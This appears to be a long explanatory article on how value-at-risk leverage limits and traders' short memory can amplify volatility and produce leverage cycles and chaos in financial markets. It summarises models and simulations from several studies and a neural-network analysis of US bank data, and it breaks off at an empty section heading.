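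Risk limits can raise volatility even when traders do not learn from the past. Daníelsson and Zigrand (2003) find this in *What Happens When You Regulate Risk?*, where traders know the true distribution of payoffs. The traders differ in how much risk they will tolerate, and the limit caps the variance of each regulated trader's portfolio. The cap does not change with recent prices or equity, so the model leaves out the procyclical part of a VaR limit.

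Suppose a bold trader tolerates three times as much risk as a cautious one, and together they must hold 100 units of an asset. Without a limit, they hold 75 and 25. If a limit caps each at 60, the cautious trader has to hold 40. In this kind of model, traders demand a discount proportional to the risk they take on, so the discount grows by 60%. The cautious trader must also buy anything more that outsiders sell, so each further sale moves the price four times as far as it would without the limit. If the cap is 45 each, the two traders can hold only 90 units, and no price clears the market.

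Daníelsson and Zigrand prove more general versions of these results. Tighter limits raise risk premiums, make markets thinner and prices more volatile, and cause unrelated assets to move together. If every institution faces a tight enough limit, a large sale can leave no one who is allowed to buy. Guaranteeing a buyer requires exempting some traders from the limits, and Daníelsson and Zigrand suggest hedge funds as the natural candidates.

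Daníelsson and Zigrand add a crisis to the model to give a reason for having limits. Firms may suddenly need cash, and their shareholders have to lend it in proportion to their holdings. If the shareholders fall too far short, all output is lost. Bold traders who have borrowed to buy shares have no cash to lend, and each of them ignores the danger because no single portfolio decides the outcome. A limit spreads the shares more evenly, so more shareholders can lend. When every institution is under the limit and all start with the same wealth, tightening it makes a collapse less likely.

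Both conditions matter. Suppose the example also includes a hedge fund that is as bold as the first trader and exempt from the limit. Without a limit, the first trader and the hedge fund each hold about 43 units, and the second trader holds about 14. When the two regulated traders are limited to 30 units each, the hedge fund's holding rises to 52.5. If the hedge fund has already borrowed heavily, the limit has moved risk to the institution least able to help in a crisis, and Daníelsson and Zigrand show that this effect can outweigh the benefit. Unequal wealth can also reverse the result, because the limit may move shares from rich, bold institutions to cautious ones without enough cash.

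They conclude that the best limit is moderately strict and covers some institutions but not all. The size of the benefit depends on the model's crisis, which they acknowledge is very stylised, but the costs in ordinary trading follow from the limit alone.

### When lenders set the limit

Leverage can rise and collapse without a regulator. In the leverage cycle described by the economist John Geanakoplos, lenders limit leverage through the margin, also called the haircut. Investors disagree about what an asset is worth, and the optimists borrow from the others to buy it, using it as collateral.

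Suppose the asset costs 95 and could be worth as little as 70 when the loan falls due. A lender who wants to be certain of repayment lends 70, so the buyer pays 25 in cash and has leverage of 3.8. Bad news then takes the price to 70 and makes the future more uncertain, so that the next fall could be to 20. Lenders now offer only 20, so a buyer needs 50 in cash and leverage drops to 1.4. The optimists who bought at 95 have lost everything they put in, and the remaining buyers are less optimistic and can borrow less. That is part of the reason the price fell as far as 70.

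Geanakoplos points out that margins on new loans can tighten long before average leverage falls. Danielsson and colleagues apply this to the last crisis. They say conditions were already worsening in late 2006 and early 2007, although leverage measured on all assets stayed high until 2009. This is consistent with the puzzling fact that most of the investment banks were still increasing their leverage in early 2008.

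In *Intermediary Leverage Cycles and Financial Stability*, Adrian and Boyarchenko (2014) put a risk-based limit into a model of the whole economy. Households can own productive capital directly or lend to financial intermediaries, which are better at creating new capital. Intermediaries must hold equity in proportion to the riskiness of their assets. The shocks to the economy have constant variance, but the volatility of asset prices and consumption growth changes over time. When volatility is low, intermediaries borrow more, and the danger of a later crisis grows. If their net worth falls below a threshold, they write down their debts and households take the loss.

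In normal times, consumption grows faster and fluctuates less than in an economy with constant leverage, but the model economy is exposed to these crises. Households do best with a limit of medium strictness, since a loose one lets intermediaries take too much risk and a tight one holds back investment. Intermediaries in the model cannot issue shares. Adrian and Boyarchenko say regulation would matter less if they could, and real banks did raise capital in 2008.

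### Amplification is not oscillation

In each of these models with foresight, prices are volatile only if some shock comes first. The closed-form solution for volatility is σ₀ multiplied by a number, so volatility is zero if σ₀ is zero. In the model of Danielsson and colleagues, the price stops moving randomly when the news stops. Their model therefore differs from London's Millennium Bridge, to which they compare market crises. The bridge kept swaying after the gust of wind had passed because pedestrians kept adjusting their steps to its movement.

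The equilibrium condition also has solutions in which prices are volatile without any news, simply because everybody expects them to be. Danielsson and colleagues exclude these by assuming that returns become riskless as the value investors, the only source of news, shrink to nothing. The assumption is reasonable, but without it, foresight alone would not rule out this kind of volatility. Even then, the price would wander at random rather than swing back and forth.

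Regular swings in leverage arise when traders don't foresee the effect of their own rebalancing. In the earlier example, traders reset their limit each evening from that day's volatility, and their leverage went from 43 to 25 to 33 before it settled near 30. Traders with foresight would have gone straight to 30. In a thinner market, with γ at 40 instead of 100, the steady state is leverage of about 21 and daily volatility of about 2%. Traders who reset every evening never reach it. If they start at 25, their leverage goes to 17.2, 25.6, 16.6 and 26.2, and the swings keep widening although the news is no more volatile than before. Traders with foresight would choose 21 and stay there, though they would still face twice the volatility that news alone would cause.

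In this literature, self-sustaining swings come from traders who misjudge risk or their own effect on prices, though this is a pattern across models and not a theorem. Danielsson and colleagues mention that their model could be extended with moving-average estimates of volatility, so that the market's history would affect the next crisis. Whether agents that learn would end up with correct expectations is a separate question. Daníelsson (2003) writes in *On the Feasibility of Risk Based Regulation* that most if not all of the risk models in use forecast from historical data and assume that their users do not affect prices. Those users are therefore closer to the traders who reset every evening than to those who stay at 21.

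## How does a short memory turn a steady market into cycles and chaos?

The traders who reset their limit every evening in that thin market had no memory. Mazzarisi and colleagues add memory to the same loop and work out how much a market needs to settle. With enough memory, leverage returns to its steady state after a disturbance. With less, it swings between a high and a low value for as long as the rule stays in force. With less still, it can become chaotic, moving irregularly although a fixed rule produces every step. Both the swings and the chaos can occur without the news getting worse.

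### What happens between two resets

As in the example with evening resets, traders in the model reset their leverage target at the end of each period, which might be a month, and rebalance many times in between.

Corsi, Marmi and Lillo (2016), in *When Micro Prudence Increases Macro Risk*, had already worked out what happens within a period. In the one-asset case, each price move causes another one φ times as large, where

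$$\varphi = \frac{\lambda-1}{\gamma}.$$

The feedback dies out only while φ is below 1, which requires leverage λ to be below γ + 1, where γ is market liquidity. Above that ceiling, each move causes a bigger one, and Corsi and colleagues find bubbles and crashes that grow explosively. With many assets, the ceiling depends on the average of 1/γ across them, so one very illiquid asset can lower it for the whole market.

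Below the ceiling, the successive moves add up, so that news which first moves the price by ε moves it by ε/(1 − φ) in total. Write √Σ for the volatility that news alone would cause over the whole period. If traders rebalance very often, actual volatility over the period is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{\Sigma}}{1-\varphi}.$$

The effect looks much smaller in single price moves. When φ is 0.5, each small move is only about 15% more volatile than news alone would make it, but volatility over the whole period doubles, because the follow-on moves all go in the same direction as the first.

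### From one limit to the next

At the end of the period, the traders update their moving-average estimate with memory ω and take the highest leverage the limit allows, 1/(ασ). For a 95% limit and normally distributed returns, α is 1.64. Leverage λ in one period therefore determines leverage λ′ in the next:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda'^2} = \frac{\omega}{\lambda^2} + \frac{(1-\omega)\,\alpha^2\,\Sigma}{(1-\varphi)^2}.$$

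In the last term, Mazzarisi and colleagues write Σ(1 + 2φ/(1 − φ))/(1 − φ²) instead of Σ/(1 − φ)², but the two are equal.

The equation has no random term. Prices move at random within each period, but traders who rebalance often enough collect so many observations that they estimate the period's volatility without sampling error. Leverage therefore follows a fixed rule, and any irregularity in it comes from that rule.

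The traders also measure past volatility correctly. Their mistake is applying last period's volatility to the next period, when their own leverage, and therefore φ, will be different.

### The steady state and how the market loses it

In a steady state λ′ equals λ. The terms in ω then cancel, and solving for leverage gives

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\gamma+1}{1+\gamma\,\alpha\sqrt{\Sigma}}.$$

Memory has no effect on where the steady state is. It determines whether the market can stay there.

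To see why, suppose that leverage is slightly above λ\*. Part of the excess survives into the next period, because the old estimate still counts. But the extra leverage has also raised volatility, so the new observation pushes leverage down, possibly below λ\*. Differentiating the equation at the steady state gives the net effect. A small deviation is multiplied each period by

$$\omega - (1-\omega)\,k, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\gamma\,\alpha\sqrt{\Sigma}}.$$

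The number k compares how far the traders could push down the price with the risk from news alone. It equals 1/γ, the price fall if the traders sold everything, divided by α√Σ, the VaR per dollar of assets that they would report if only news moved prices.

A deviation shrinks as long as the multiplier is between −1 and 1. It can never exceed 1, so the market loses its steady state when the multiplier passes −1. That happens when

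$$\omega < \frac{k-1}{k+1}.$$

If k is below 1, the right-hand side is negative, so the market settles down even when traders have no memory. If k is above 1, it settles down only when their memory exceeds some minimum.

Mazzarisi and colleagues plot the one-asset rule for α = 1.64, γ = 100 and √Σ = 0.005, which means outside volatility is 0.5% per period. News alone would give a VaR of 0.82%, and selling everything would move the price by 1%, so k is 1.22. Steady-state leverage is 55.5 and the critical memory is about 0.10. The table follows three groups of traders who all start with leverage of 60.

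| Resets | ω = 0 | ω = 0.05 | ω = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 53.4 |
| 2 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 56.1 |
| 3 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |
| 4 | 65.5 | 62.1 | 55.6 |
| Eventually | Passes the ceiling of 101 | Alternates between 73.2 and 34.6 | 55.5 |

Without memory, the rule becomes linear, λ′ = k(γ + 1 − λ), and each reset moves leverage to the opposite side of its steady level, exactly 22% farther away than before. After eleven resets, leverage is down to about 15. The twelfth would raise it to 104, above the ceiling at which φ reaches 1, so the model breaks down.

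A memory of 0.05 is too short to restore the steady state but long enough to stop the growth. Leverage ends up alternating between two values, and the traders misjudge volatility each time. When leverage is 73, they expect volatility of 0.83% and get 1.80%. They then cut leverage to 35 and expect 1.76%, but with so little borrowing in the market they get 0.75%, so they borrow heavily again. Mazzarisi and colleagues describe this as panic alternating with over-optimism. Corsi and colleagues had noticed the underlying error in a market where leverage drifts in one direction. Past data understate risk while leverage is rising and overstate it while leverage is falling.

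The evening resets in the earlier thin market follow the same equation, with ω = 0, a 99% limit, γ of 40 and outside volatility of 1% a day. These values give a k of 1.07, just above 1, which is why the swings widened slowly. If traders had given the previous estimate a weight of 0.04, leverage would have settled at 21.

These leverages are illustrations, not forecasts. At a leverage of 73, a 1.4% price fall wipes out a trader's equity, but the rule does not include bankruptcy. The value of γ is also an assumption, and only k carries over to other markets.

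### Why a calmer world is less stable

In this model, a market with less news is harder to keep steady because traders can borrow more when news is calm. The next table shows the effect of changing only outside volatility, with γ fixed at 100 and α at 1.64.

| Outside volatility per period | Steady-state leverage | Volatility in the steady state | k | Memory needed to stay steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
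| 1.0% | 38 | 1.6% | 0.61 | None |
| 0.5% | 55 | 1.1% | 1.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.3% | 68 | 0.9% | 2.03 | 0.34 |
| 0.15% | 81 | 0.75% | 4.07 | 0.61 |

Outside volatility falls by 85% from the first row to the last, but actual volatility only halves because the traders' own activity makes up the difference. As leverage approaches its ceiling of 101, φ approaches 1 and volatility becomes increasingly sensitive to small changes in leverage. Raising leverage from 38 to 39 increases volatility by 1.6%, while raising it from 81 to 82 increases volatility by more than 5%. Traders with a short memory react in full to these jumps in volatility.

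The threshold k = 1 corresponds to outside volatility of 0.61%. Above that level, Mazzarisi and colleagues find that the steady state is stable however short the memory is. At 0.61%, leverage is half its ceiling, and rebalancing roughly doubles the volatility that news alone would cause. Whatever the particular numbers, very short memory becomes dangerous when traders' own reactions account for about half of the market's volatility or more.

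Intermediaries in Adrian and Boyarchenko's model also borrow more in calm times, and risk being overextended when a later shock hits. With a short memory, cycles and chaos can arise without a shock.

Liquidity acts through the same ratio. With outside volatility of 0.5% and a memory of 0.4, the market in the worked example is well inside the steady region. If liquidity γ halves to 50, the critical memory rises to 0.42 and the market begins to cycle, even though the traders follow the same rule. Mazzarisi and colleagues point out that a sudden loss of liquidity can therefore move a market from the steady regime into cycles.

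Whether k can exceed 1 in a real market depends mostly on γ, which is hard to measure. Suppose news moves a share index by 4% a month. The 95% VaR from news alone is then 6.6%, so for k to exceed 1, the traders under the limit would have to hold enough that selling all of it would push the index down by more than 6.6%. That is far-fetched for one bank but possible for all the leveraged holders of a market together.

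### From two values to chaos

As memory falls further below the critical value, the gap between the two alternating leverages widens until this cycle becomes unstable. Leverage then repeats every four periods, then every eight, and each doubling takes a smaller change in ω than the one before. This is a period-doubling cascade, and for some memories shorter than those in the cascade, leverage never repeats.

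The cascade happens because the rule has a single hump. An increase in leverage this period raises next period's leverage when leverage is low, because the old volatility estimate carries over, but lowers it when leverage is high, because of the volatility it causes. The best-known equation of this type is the logistic map, which the biologist Robert May made famous in 1976 as an example of how simple rules can produce very complicated results.

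*Analysis of bank leverage via dynamical systems and deep neural networks* (Lillo, Livieri and colleagues, 2021) gives a condition for when a hump of this kind can produce chaos. The condition depends on c, the leverage at which the hump peaks. Applying the rule to c gives the highest leverage the rule can produce, and applying it again gives the leverage that follows. If this second value is above c, the market ends in a steady state or a cycle of two values. If it is below c, longer cycles and chaos are possible.

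In the worked example, the criterion allows chaos only in a narrow range of memory. With outside volatility of 0.5%, chaos needs a memory below about 0.03, but below about 0.002 leverage exceeds the ceiling. With outside volatility of 0.15%, the range is much wider, from about 0.27 to 0.55. *Chaos and Synchronization in Financial Leverages Dynamics* (Ioffredi, Marmi and Tanzi, 2026) plots a case close to this second one, in which period doublings lead to chaos as memory shrinks.

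The standard test for chaos is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearly identical starting points move apart. For a rule f that turns one period's leverage into the next, it is

$$\Lambda = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\ln\left|f'(\lambda_t)\right|.$$

A negative value means that small differences die out, as they do around a steady state or a regular cycle, while a positive value means chaos if the system stays within bounds.

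Lillo and colleagues calculate one case with a memory of 0.39 and a steady state at 79.5% of the ceiling. If γ is 100 and the limit is 95%, that corresponds to outside volatility of about 0.16% per period and steady-state leverage of 80. The exponent is 0.40, so a small difference grows by about half at each reset. The table applies the rule to two markets that are identical except for their starting leverage, which is 60.0 in one and 60.1 in the other.

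| Resets | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0 | 60.1 |
| 1 | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| 4 | 56.0 | 56.7 |
| 8 | 54.4 | 50.7 |
| 11 | 84.6 | 67.4 |

For the first few resets, the two markets are practically indistinguishable. By the eleventh, traders in the first hold about a quarter more assets per dollar of equity than those in the second. If resets were monthly, a risk manager who knew the rule exactly, but current leverage only to the nearest whole number, could not predict leverage a year ahead. Leverage still stays within bounds that are easy to calculate. With this memory, it never exceeds about 91 and, after the first few resets, never falls below about 47.

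Only some of the memories in the region where chaos is possible produce it. Ioffredi and colleagues state that these memories make up a set of positive length, but that memories producing regular cycles lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. A tiny change in ω can therefore turn an irregular market into a periodic one. This would make chaos a fragile finding if real markets followed the rule exactly, but they don't, and a little noise smooths the pattern out. In one of the periodic cases that Lillo and colleagues examine, the exponent is −0.16 without noise. It rises to 0.38 when the traders rebalance a thousand times per period, which leaves some error in their volatility estimates, and returns to −0.16 with a billion rebalancings. In markets well inside the steady region, the exponent is negative with or without noise.

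The mathematical evidence for chaos became more rigorous over these papers. Mazzarisi and colleagues showed the cascade and the positive exponents by computer, and described their paper as the first analytical proof of chaos in this setting. Lillo and colleagues considered that demonstration suggestive but not rigorous, and proved results for a broad class of one-hump rules. They checked by computer, but did not prove, that the leverage rule meets one of the conditions of that class.

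### Thirty banks and sixty assets

The one-asset rule simplifies a larger model in which Mazzarisi and colleagues simulate 30 banks and 60 assets. Each bank chooses its leverage and how many assets to hold, then picks that many at random and puts the same amount into each. Each additional asset brings information and administration costs equal to 10% of the bank's initial equity in the basic case, while the assets earn 8% more than the interest on its debt. Outside news gives each asset volatility of 3% per period, and a common factor adds another 0.3%.

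With 3% volatility and a single asset, k would be only 0.2 and the market would not cycle. But a portfolio of all 60 assets has outside volatility of about 0.49%, almost the same as in the worked example, because most of the news about individual assets cancels out. Banks can therefore borrow far more than they could if they held a single asset. The feedback does not cancel out in the same way, because banks with overlapping portfolios sell the same assets at the same time. For the market as a whole, the feedback is still (λ − 1)/γ.

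The large model behaves much like the small one. As ω falls, the steady state becomes a two-period cycle, then longer cycles, and finally chaos, with positive Lyapunov exponents at small ω. The swings grow larger as memory shrinks. Below an even lower threshold of ω, φ exceeds 1 and the price process is no longer stationary.

Loosening the VaR limit can also push the market across these thresholds. Mazzarisi and colleagues hold ω at 0.1 and vary the probability of exceeding the limit. The market is steady at 5%, a cycle replaces the steady state at 6%, and leverage becomes chaotic at about 7% or 8%. The exact tipping point is uncertain because they represent the 6% limit by an α of 1.5, which corresponds to about 6.7% under the normal distribution. A looser limit is still clearly destabilizing, because a smaller α raises k in the formula, just as calmer news does. In the one-asset example,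 a true 6% limit raises the critical memory from 0.10 to 0.125.

Cheaper diversification also destabilizes the market. Halving its cost from 10% to 5% of equity breaks the steady state at the same memory, and adding new kinds of assets raises the memory the market needs to stay steady. Corsi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for banks that never update their risk estimates. In one of their simulations, diversification suddenly becomes cheaper. Each bank makes its own portfolio safer and is therefore allowed to borrow more, so leverage rises from 10 to 60. The share of assets that two banks have in common rises from 0.1 to 0.8, and the banking sector's total assets, nearly constant until then, begin to swing widely.

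### How short is a short memory?

The critical memory of 0.10 is closer to usual practice than it appears, because ω in the model is the weight carried over from one reset to the next, while the usual settings of 0.94 and 0.97 are daily. A bank that resets monthly has a memory of only about 0.4 per reset if it uses 0.97 a day, and 0.16 if it uses 0.94.

Both banks are safe in the worked example, though the second is only just safe. If outside volatility were 0.15% a month instead of 0.5%, the market would need a memory of 0.61. The bank with a daily setting of 0.97 would then be in the range where chaos is possible, and a market of banks using 0.94 would eventually go past the ceiling. The chaotic example in the table, with a memory of 0.39, is a market of banks that use a daily setting of 0.97 and reset once a month.

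Resetting more often has mixed effects on stability, because the loss period in this model is the time between resets. Suppose the traders in the worked example switch from monthly to daily resets and keep the daily setting of 0.97. Their memory per reset rises from 0.4 to 0.97, which helps. But outside volatility over one day is only 0.09%, so the limit lets them borrow more, and steady-state leverage rises from 55 to 88. The critical memory rises from 0.10 to 0.74. The market is still steady, but rebalancing multiplies the volatility of news by more than seven.

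Suppose a trading program resets daily with an ω of 0.5. The market cycles because this is too little memory for a daily reset, although for a monthly reset it would be five times the memory needed to prevent cycles. Copying ω from one system to another that resets at a different speed therefore changes the rule, even though the number stays the same.

A longer memory always steadies the one-asset market, although it also makes traders slower to react when the news really has become worse.

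### What the derivation takes for granted

The model assumes that all banks are identical, with the same memory, limit and starting equity. Part of this assumption is harmless. Ioffredi and colleagues prove that two banks of any relative size converge to the same leverage if they have the same memory, even if they start with different leverage. The gap between their leverages, as a share of the sum, shrinks at every reset, even when both move chaotically. Banks that share a rule therefore end up acting as one large bank without coordinating. Unequal memories change the outcome.

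A second assumption is that price impact is linear, so that an order twice as large moves the price twice as far. Impact that grows with the square root of order size would amplify small price moves more and large ones less. In the simulated market of *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026), small investors who follow recent returns make the market unstable at moderate levels of herding if impact is linear, but cannot keep prices oscillating by themselves if it follows the square root. The leverage rule might therefore exaggerate how far large swings grow, though none of these researchers has recalculated it with square-root impact.

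The equation is also accurate only when rebalancing is very frequent. When Mazzarisi and colleagues make the number of rebalancings finite, leverage fluctuates around the equation's predicted path. The two-value cycle remains recognisable with a thousand or more rebalancings per period, and simulation and theory agree closely from about ten thousand. A thousand rebalancings in a month of trading means one roughly every eight minutes, a pace that a program can sustain far more easily than a bank's trading desk.

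In the simulations by Mazzarisi and colleagues, leverage swung more widely when traders rebalanced less often, so a tax on transactions, which would discourage rebalancing, could make the cycles worse. In the extreme case, with one rebalancing per reset, the model comes close to that of Aymanns and Farmer. There, under a loose limit, strong swings appear almost regardless of memory and fade only as ω approaches 1. Mazzarisi and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the swings fade, but suggest that the volatility estimates change too slowly to drive them.

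The model represents other investors only through γ, which stays the same however far prices have moved, so none of them trades on value. Models that add an investor who buys when prices look cheap produce cycles with a different shape. The model also assumes that banks always borrow as much as the limit allows and never raise new equity.

*Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026) gives some evidence of how large φ can get. It measures a similar quantity for exchange-traded funds that promise a fixed multiple of a share's daily return and must therefore buy after the share rises and sell after it falls. This quantity is the price impact of an order at the close multiplied by the total capital the funds have to rebalance. It was between 0.06 and 0.22 for the largest groups of such funds on single US shares, and averaged 0.51 for the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix after the funds were launched.

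Under the leverage rule with memoryless traders, the steady state fails when φ in that state reaches about 0.5. Most of the measured values of φ are well below this, and one is right at it. The funds cannot produce these cycles themselves, because their leverage target stays fixed when volatility changes. But if traders under short-memory VaR limits rebalanced as much in a share as those funds did in SK Hynix, the market would be at about the point where the steady state fails.

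## What do simulated leverage cycles look like, and do real banks show them?

In simulations, a leverage cycle is a long, calm rise in prices and borrowing that ends in a crash and then starts again. It requires only a bank that is large enough to move prices and doesn't account for its own effect on them, so it can happen without bad news or a short memory. The evidence from real banks is much weaker. In a study of about 5,000 US banks, roughly one in eight fell in the region where chaos is possible, but the records are short and most of the banks are too small to move prices.

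### A boom that ends itself

Aymanns and Farmer start with a bank that trades several stocks and then strip the model down until only the leverage rule is left. In the smallest version, one investor owns the entire supply of one asset, keeps its equity constant and always borrows up to the limit. The price is then proportional to the investor's leverage, and so inversely proportional to its volatility estimate σ. The model contains no news. Each return is simply the change in the estimate, and it feeds into the next estimate:

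$$r_t=\ln\frac{\sigma_{t-1}}{\sigma_t},\qquad \sigma^2_{t+1}=\omega\,\sigma^2_t+(1-\omega)\,r_t^2.$$

Suppose ω is 0.9 and the estimate is high after a crash. If no large shock follows, the estimated variance shrinks by about a tenth at each step, so leverage and the price both rise by about 5%. These steady gains are far smaller than the estimated volatility, so the estimate keeps falling.

The same 5% gain has a very different effect once the estimate is low.

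| Volatility estimate before a 5% price move | Estimate afterwards | Change in leverage and price |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.0% | +5% |
| 4% | 4.1% | −3% |
| 1% | 1.8% | −46% |

A 5% move lowers the volatility estimate when that estimate is 20%, but when it is 1%, the move is five times the usual size, so the limit tightens abruptly. The 46% fall then raises the next estimate to about 19%, and the price loses another nine tenths. No real market would fall that far, because other investors would buy, and this model has no other investors.

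Estimated risk is therefore lowest just before the crash, when the actual danger is greatest. A moving average of volatility falls while price moves are smaller than the earlier ones it includes, and leverage rises as the average falls. The estimate doesn't account for how much the investor now holds or what would happen if the investor had to sell.

The version with several stocks has one bank, three stocks and a noise trader, an investor whose portfolio changes partly at random. Prices fluctuate within a fairly narrow range when the bank does not manage its leverage, but repeatedly climb gradually and then collapse when it follows the VaR rule. The three stocks pay unrelated dividends, but their prices move together because a change in the bank's leverage changes its demand for all of them.

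### One cycle, step by step

Aymanns and colleagues put the bank in a market with a fund that never borrows. The fund buys when the price is below a fixed value of 25 and sells when it is above. The bank, which represents all investors with leverage targets, keeps 30% of its assets in the risky asset and the rest in cash. It pays dividends or raises capital to keep its equity near a target. Each time step is a tenth of a year, and the bank's volatility estimate has a memory of two years, which corresponds to an ω of 0.95 per step.

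Just after a crash, the price is low, the bank's volatility estimate still reflects large losses, and its leverage is low. Over the following years the crash fades from the estimate, the limit loosens, and the bank borrows to buy more. Its buying raises the price slowly, in changes smaller than the average in the estimate, so the limit loosens further. Eventually leverage is so high that a slight rise in the estimate requires a large sale. The sale lowers the price, which raises the estimate, and the bank has to sell again. The selling stops when the price is far enough below 25 for the fund to buy heavily. By then volatility is high and leverage is low, as at the start.

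This market has a steady state in which the price is 25, volatility is zero, and the bank has the highest leverage the rule permits, which is 75 with the standard settings. At that leverage, with 30% of the bank's assets risky, a 4.4% price fall would wipe out its equity. The bank approaches this state during the boom but cannot stay there.

A cycle takes about 15 years without random shocks. Shocks shorten it to about 10 years and make it less regular. Even without shocks, no two cycles are quite the same, because the motion is chaotic. When the bank's equity is negligible, the cycles vanish and the price settles at 25, or wanders around it if there are shocks.

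Without shocks, Aymanns and colleagues find three regimes as the bank's leverage rises. At low leverage, the market always returns to its steady state. At higher leverage, there are cycles and chaos, but prices stay within bounds. At still higher leverage, the price heads toward zero or infinity and the model breaks down. The boundaries between regimes also depend on the bank's size relative to the fund and the share of the bank's assets that is risky. Multiplying leverage, relative size and risky share gives roughly the bank's power over the price.

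Random shocks lower the leverage at which instability begins. Aymanns and colleagues measure this by calculating the Lyapunov exponent from two copies of the market that receive identical shocks. Under a VaR rule, the exponent turns positive at clearly lower leverage than the threshold for instability without shocks. Part of the gap may arise because the calculation without shocks uses steady-state leverage, while the one with shocks uses average target leverage.

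This differs from the one-asset rule of Mazzarisi and colleagues, where the leverage at which the steady state fails does not depend on the amount of news. In the model with a fund, that leverage falls.

### Why a long memory does not prevent it

The two models also seem to disagree about memory. With an ω of 0.95, under the one-asset rule, a market stays steady until each price move causes another 0.975 times as large. Rebalancing would by then multiply the volatility of the news by 40. Aymanns and colleagues get cycles with the same ω under far less extreme conditions.

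The models differ because they include different trades. The one-asset rule includes the trades between resets but leaves out the trade that moves traders from the old target to the new one. In Aymanns and Farmer's smallest model, that is the only trade. A long memory makes that trade more gradual, but the bank keeps buying as long as estimated volatility keeps falling.

The bank would not see the danger by using more data, either. Two or even ten years of prices come from a market in which the bank mostly held less than it holds at the top of a boom. It would have to work out how its own sales would affect the price. Aymanns and Farmer make this point by comparing their banks, which learn only from past prices and overshoot, with those of Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, which foresee the volatility their trading causes and settle into an equilibrium. The comparison is persuasive but imperfect,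 because the models also differ in other respects.

Memory still matters somewhat, but leverage matters more. Aymanns and Farmer vary memory in a model with one bank, one stock and a noise trader. Longer memory helps until ω reaches about 0.96 per step, after which the range of settings that keep prices steady shrinks again. They don't fully understand why, but suspect it has to do with how long the noise trader takes to return to its usual portfolio. Prices were reasonably steady only when the bank's leverage, for a given volatility estimate, was at most about a third of what a 99% value-at-risk limit with normal returns would allow.

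### How far to trust the simulated cycle

Aymanns and colleagues chose the bank's riskiness and size so that the model's cycle would last roughly ten years and the price would halve in the crash. The result resembles the history of US markets. In the years before 2007, expected volatility in US shares fell, while share prices and securities dealers' leverage rose. During the crisis, the dealers halved their leverage within a single quarter. Because the model was tuned to this one episode, the resemblance can show only that the mechanism could have produced it, and Aymanns and colleagues claim no more than that.

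They took the two-year memory from industry practice, citing RiskMetrics, but this choice is doubtful. The RiskMetrics setting of 0.97 a day gives a memory of about 33 trading days, roughly a fifteenth of two years. The period of the cycle varied about a hundredfold over the range of memories they tried. If the period shrank in proportion to the memory, banks using 0.97 a day would go through a cycle in about one year instead of 15, but US share prices aren't known to boom and crash every year.

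The model also fails to match both the size of the crash and the leverage of real banks at once. When the crash and the length of the cycle are about right, the bank's leverage is around 6, while real banks' leverage is around 20. Aymanns and colleagues call this a clear weakness. They suggest that real banks hedge, so a given amount of leverage exposes them to less risk than it would if they held a single asset.

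Both papers use one bank to represent many. Aymanns and Farmer justify this by noting that identical banks could always be merged into one. That is true, but it leaves open what happens when banks differ. Ioffredi and colleagues use the one-asset rule to model two banks that hold the same asset but have different memories. If one bank is much larger, its memory determines how both banks' leverage behaves. The small bank's leverage repeats regularly when the large bank's does and is irregular when the large bank's is chaotic, however long the small bank's own memory.

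Crashes can also happen under a fixed leverage limit. Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility*, simulate ten funds that buy an asset only when it is cheap. Without borrowing, the funds steady the price, and returns are close to a normal distribution. When the funds can borrow enough to hold up to ten times their wealth in the asset, a fall in the price can push them over that ceiling and force them to sell when the asset is cheapest. Large falls then become far more common than under a normal distribution. The chance of a fall greater than R shrinks roughly as R to the power −2.5, so a fall twice as large is only about six times rarer. For US shares the power is about −3, which the simulation reproduces with a ceiling of about 7.5. The crashes usually follow ordinary fluctuations in outside demand. Between crashes, the funds that borrow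 most earn the most and attract new money, so average leverage gradually rises. If the ceiling starts between 7 and 15, more funds default when lenders lower it after volatile periods, as a VaR limit would, than when it stays fixed, even though the adjusted ceiling is never above the fixed one.

### Five thousand US banks

Lillo and colleagues looked for chaos in the leverage of real banks, using the quarterly reports of 5,031 US commercial banks and savings institutions from March 2001 to December 2014. They count 59 observations per bank, although those dates span only 56 quarters. They kept only institutions that were present throughout, so the sample excludes every bank that failed or was taken over in the 2008 crisis.

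Lillo and colleagues wanted to estimate each bank's memory ω and the steady state of its leverage rule. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the values that make the observed data most probable. It works badly here, partly because a bank may reset its target several times between two quarterly reports. So they simulated a million series from the leverage rule with noise and trained neural networks to recover the parameters used to generate them. One network estimates the number of resets between two reports, and others then estimate ω and the steady state. On simulated series not used in training, the typical error was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

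The networks estimated that 55% of the banks reset about every six weeks, 43% every month and only 1% every quarter. About 12% of the banks had settings in the region where chaos is possible. These banks were not necessarily chaotic, since regular cycles occur there too. They tended to be larger than the other banks.

The networks' accuracy on simulated data shows that they can recover the settings of the leverage rule when the data follow that rule. But they would also estimate a memory and a steady state for a bank that had never used a VaR limit. Many of these banks may not have let such a limit govern their borrowing, since in Adrian and Shin's data securities dealers behaved like traders under a VaR limit and commercial banks did not.

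Market liquidity, γ, is a bigger problem, because the rule cannot be fitted without a value for it and the balance sheets do not contain one. Lillo and colleagues discarded 662 series with outliers and set γ for all banks to the highest leverage in the remaining series, 15.97, which scales every bank's leverage to between 0 and 1. The steady state can become unstable only if it lies above the middle of that scale. With γ at about 16, that requires leverage above 9, which is ordinary for a bank. With γ at 100, the value Mazzarisi and colleagues used in their simulations, it would require leverage above 51, which none of the remaining banks came near. The 12% therefore depends on the choice of γ and could have been zero.

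The fit also treats each bank, or a group of banks identical to it, as the whole market. But a small-town bank does not move the prices of its assets. In the two-bank model of Ioffredi and colleagues, its leverage would follow that of the large banks, so the settings estimated from its reports would not be its actual settings.

### Can 59 observations separate chaos from noise?

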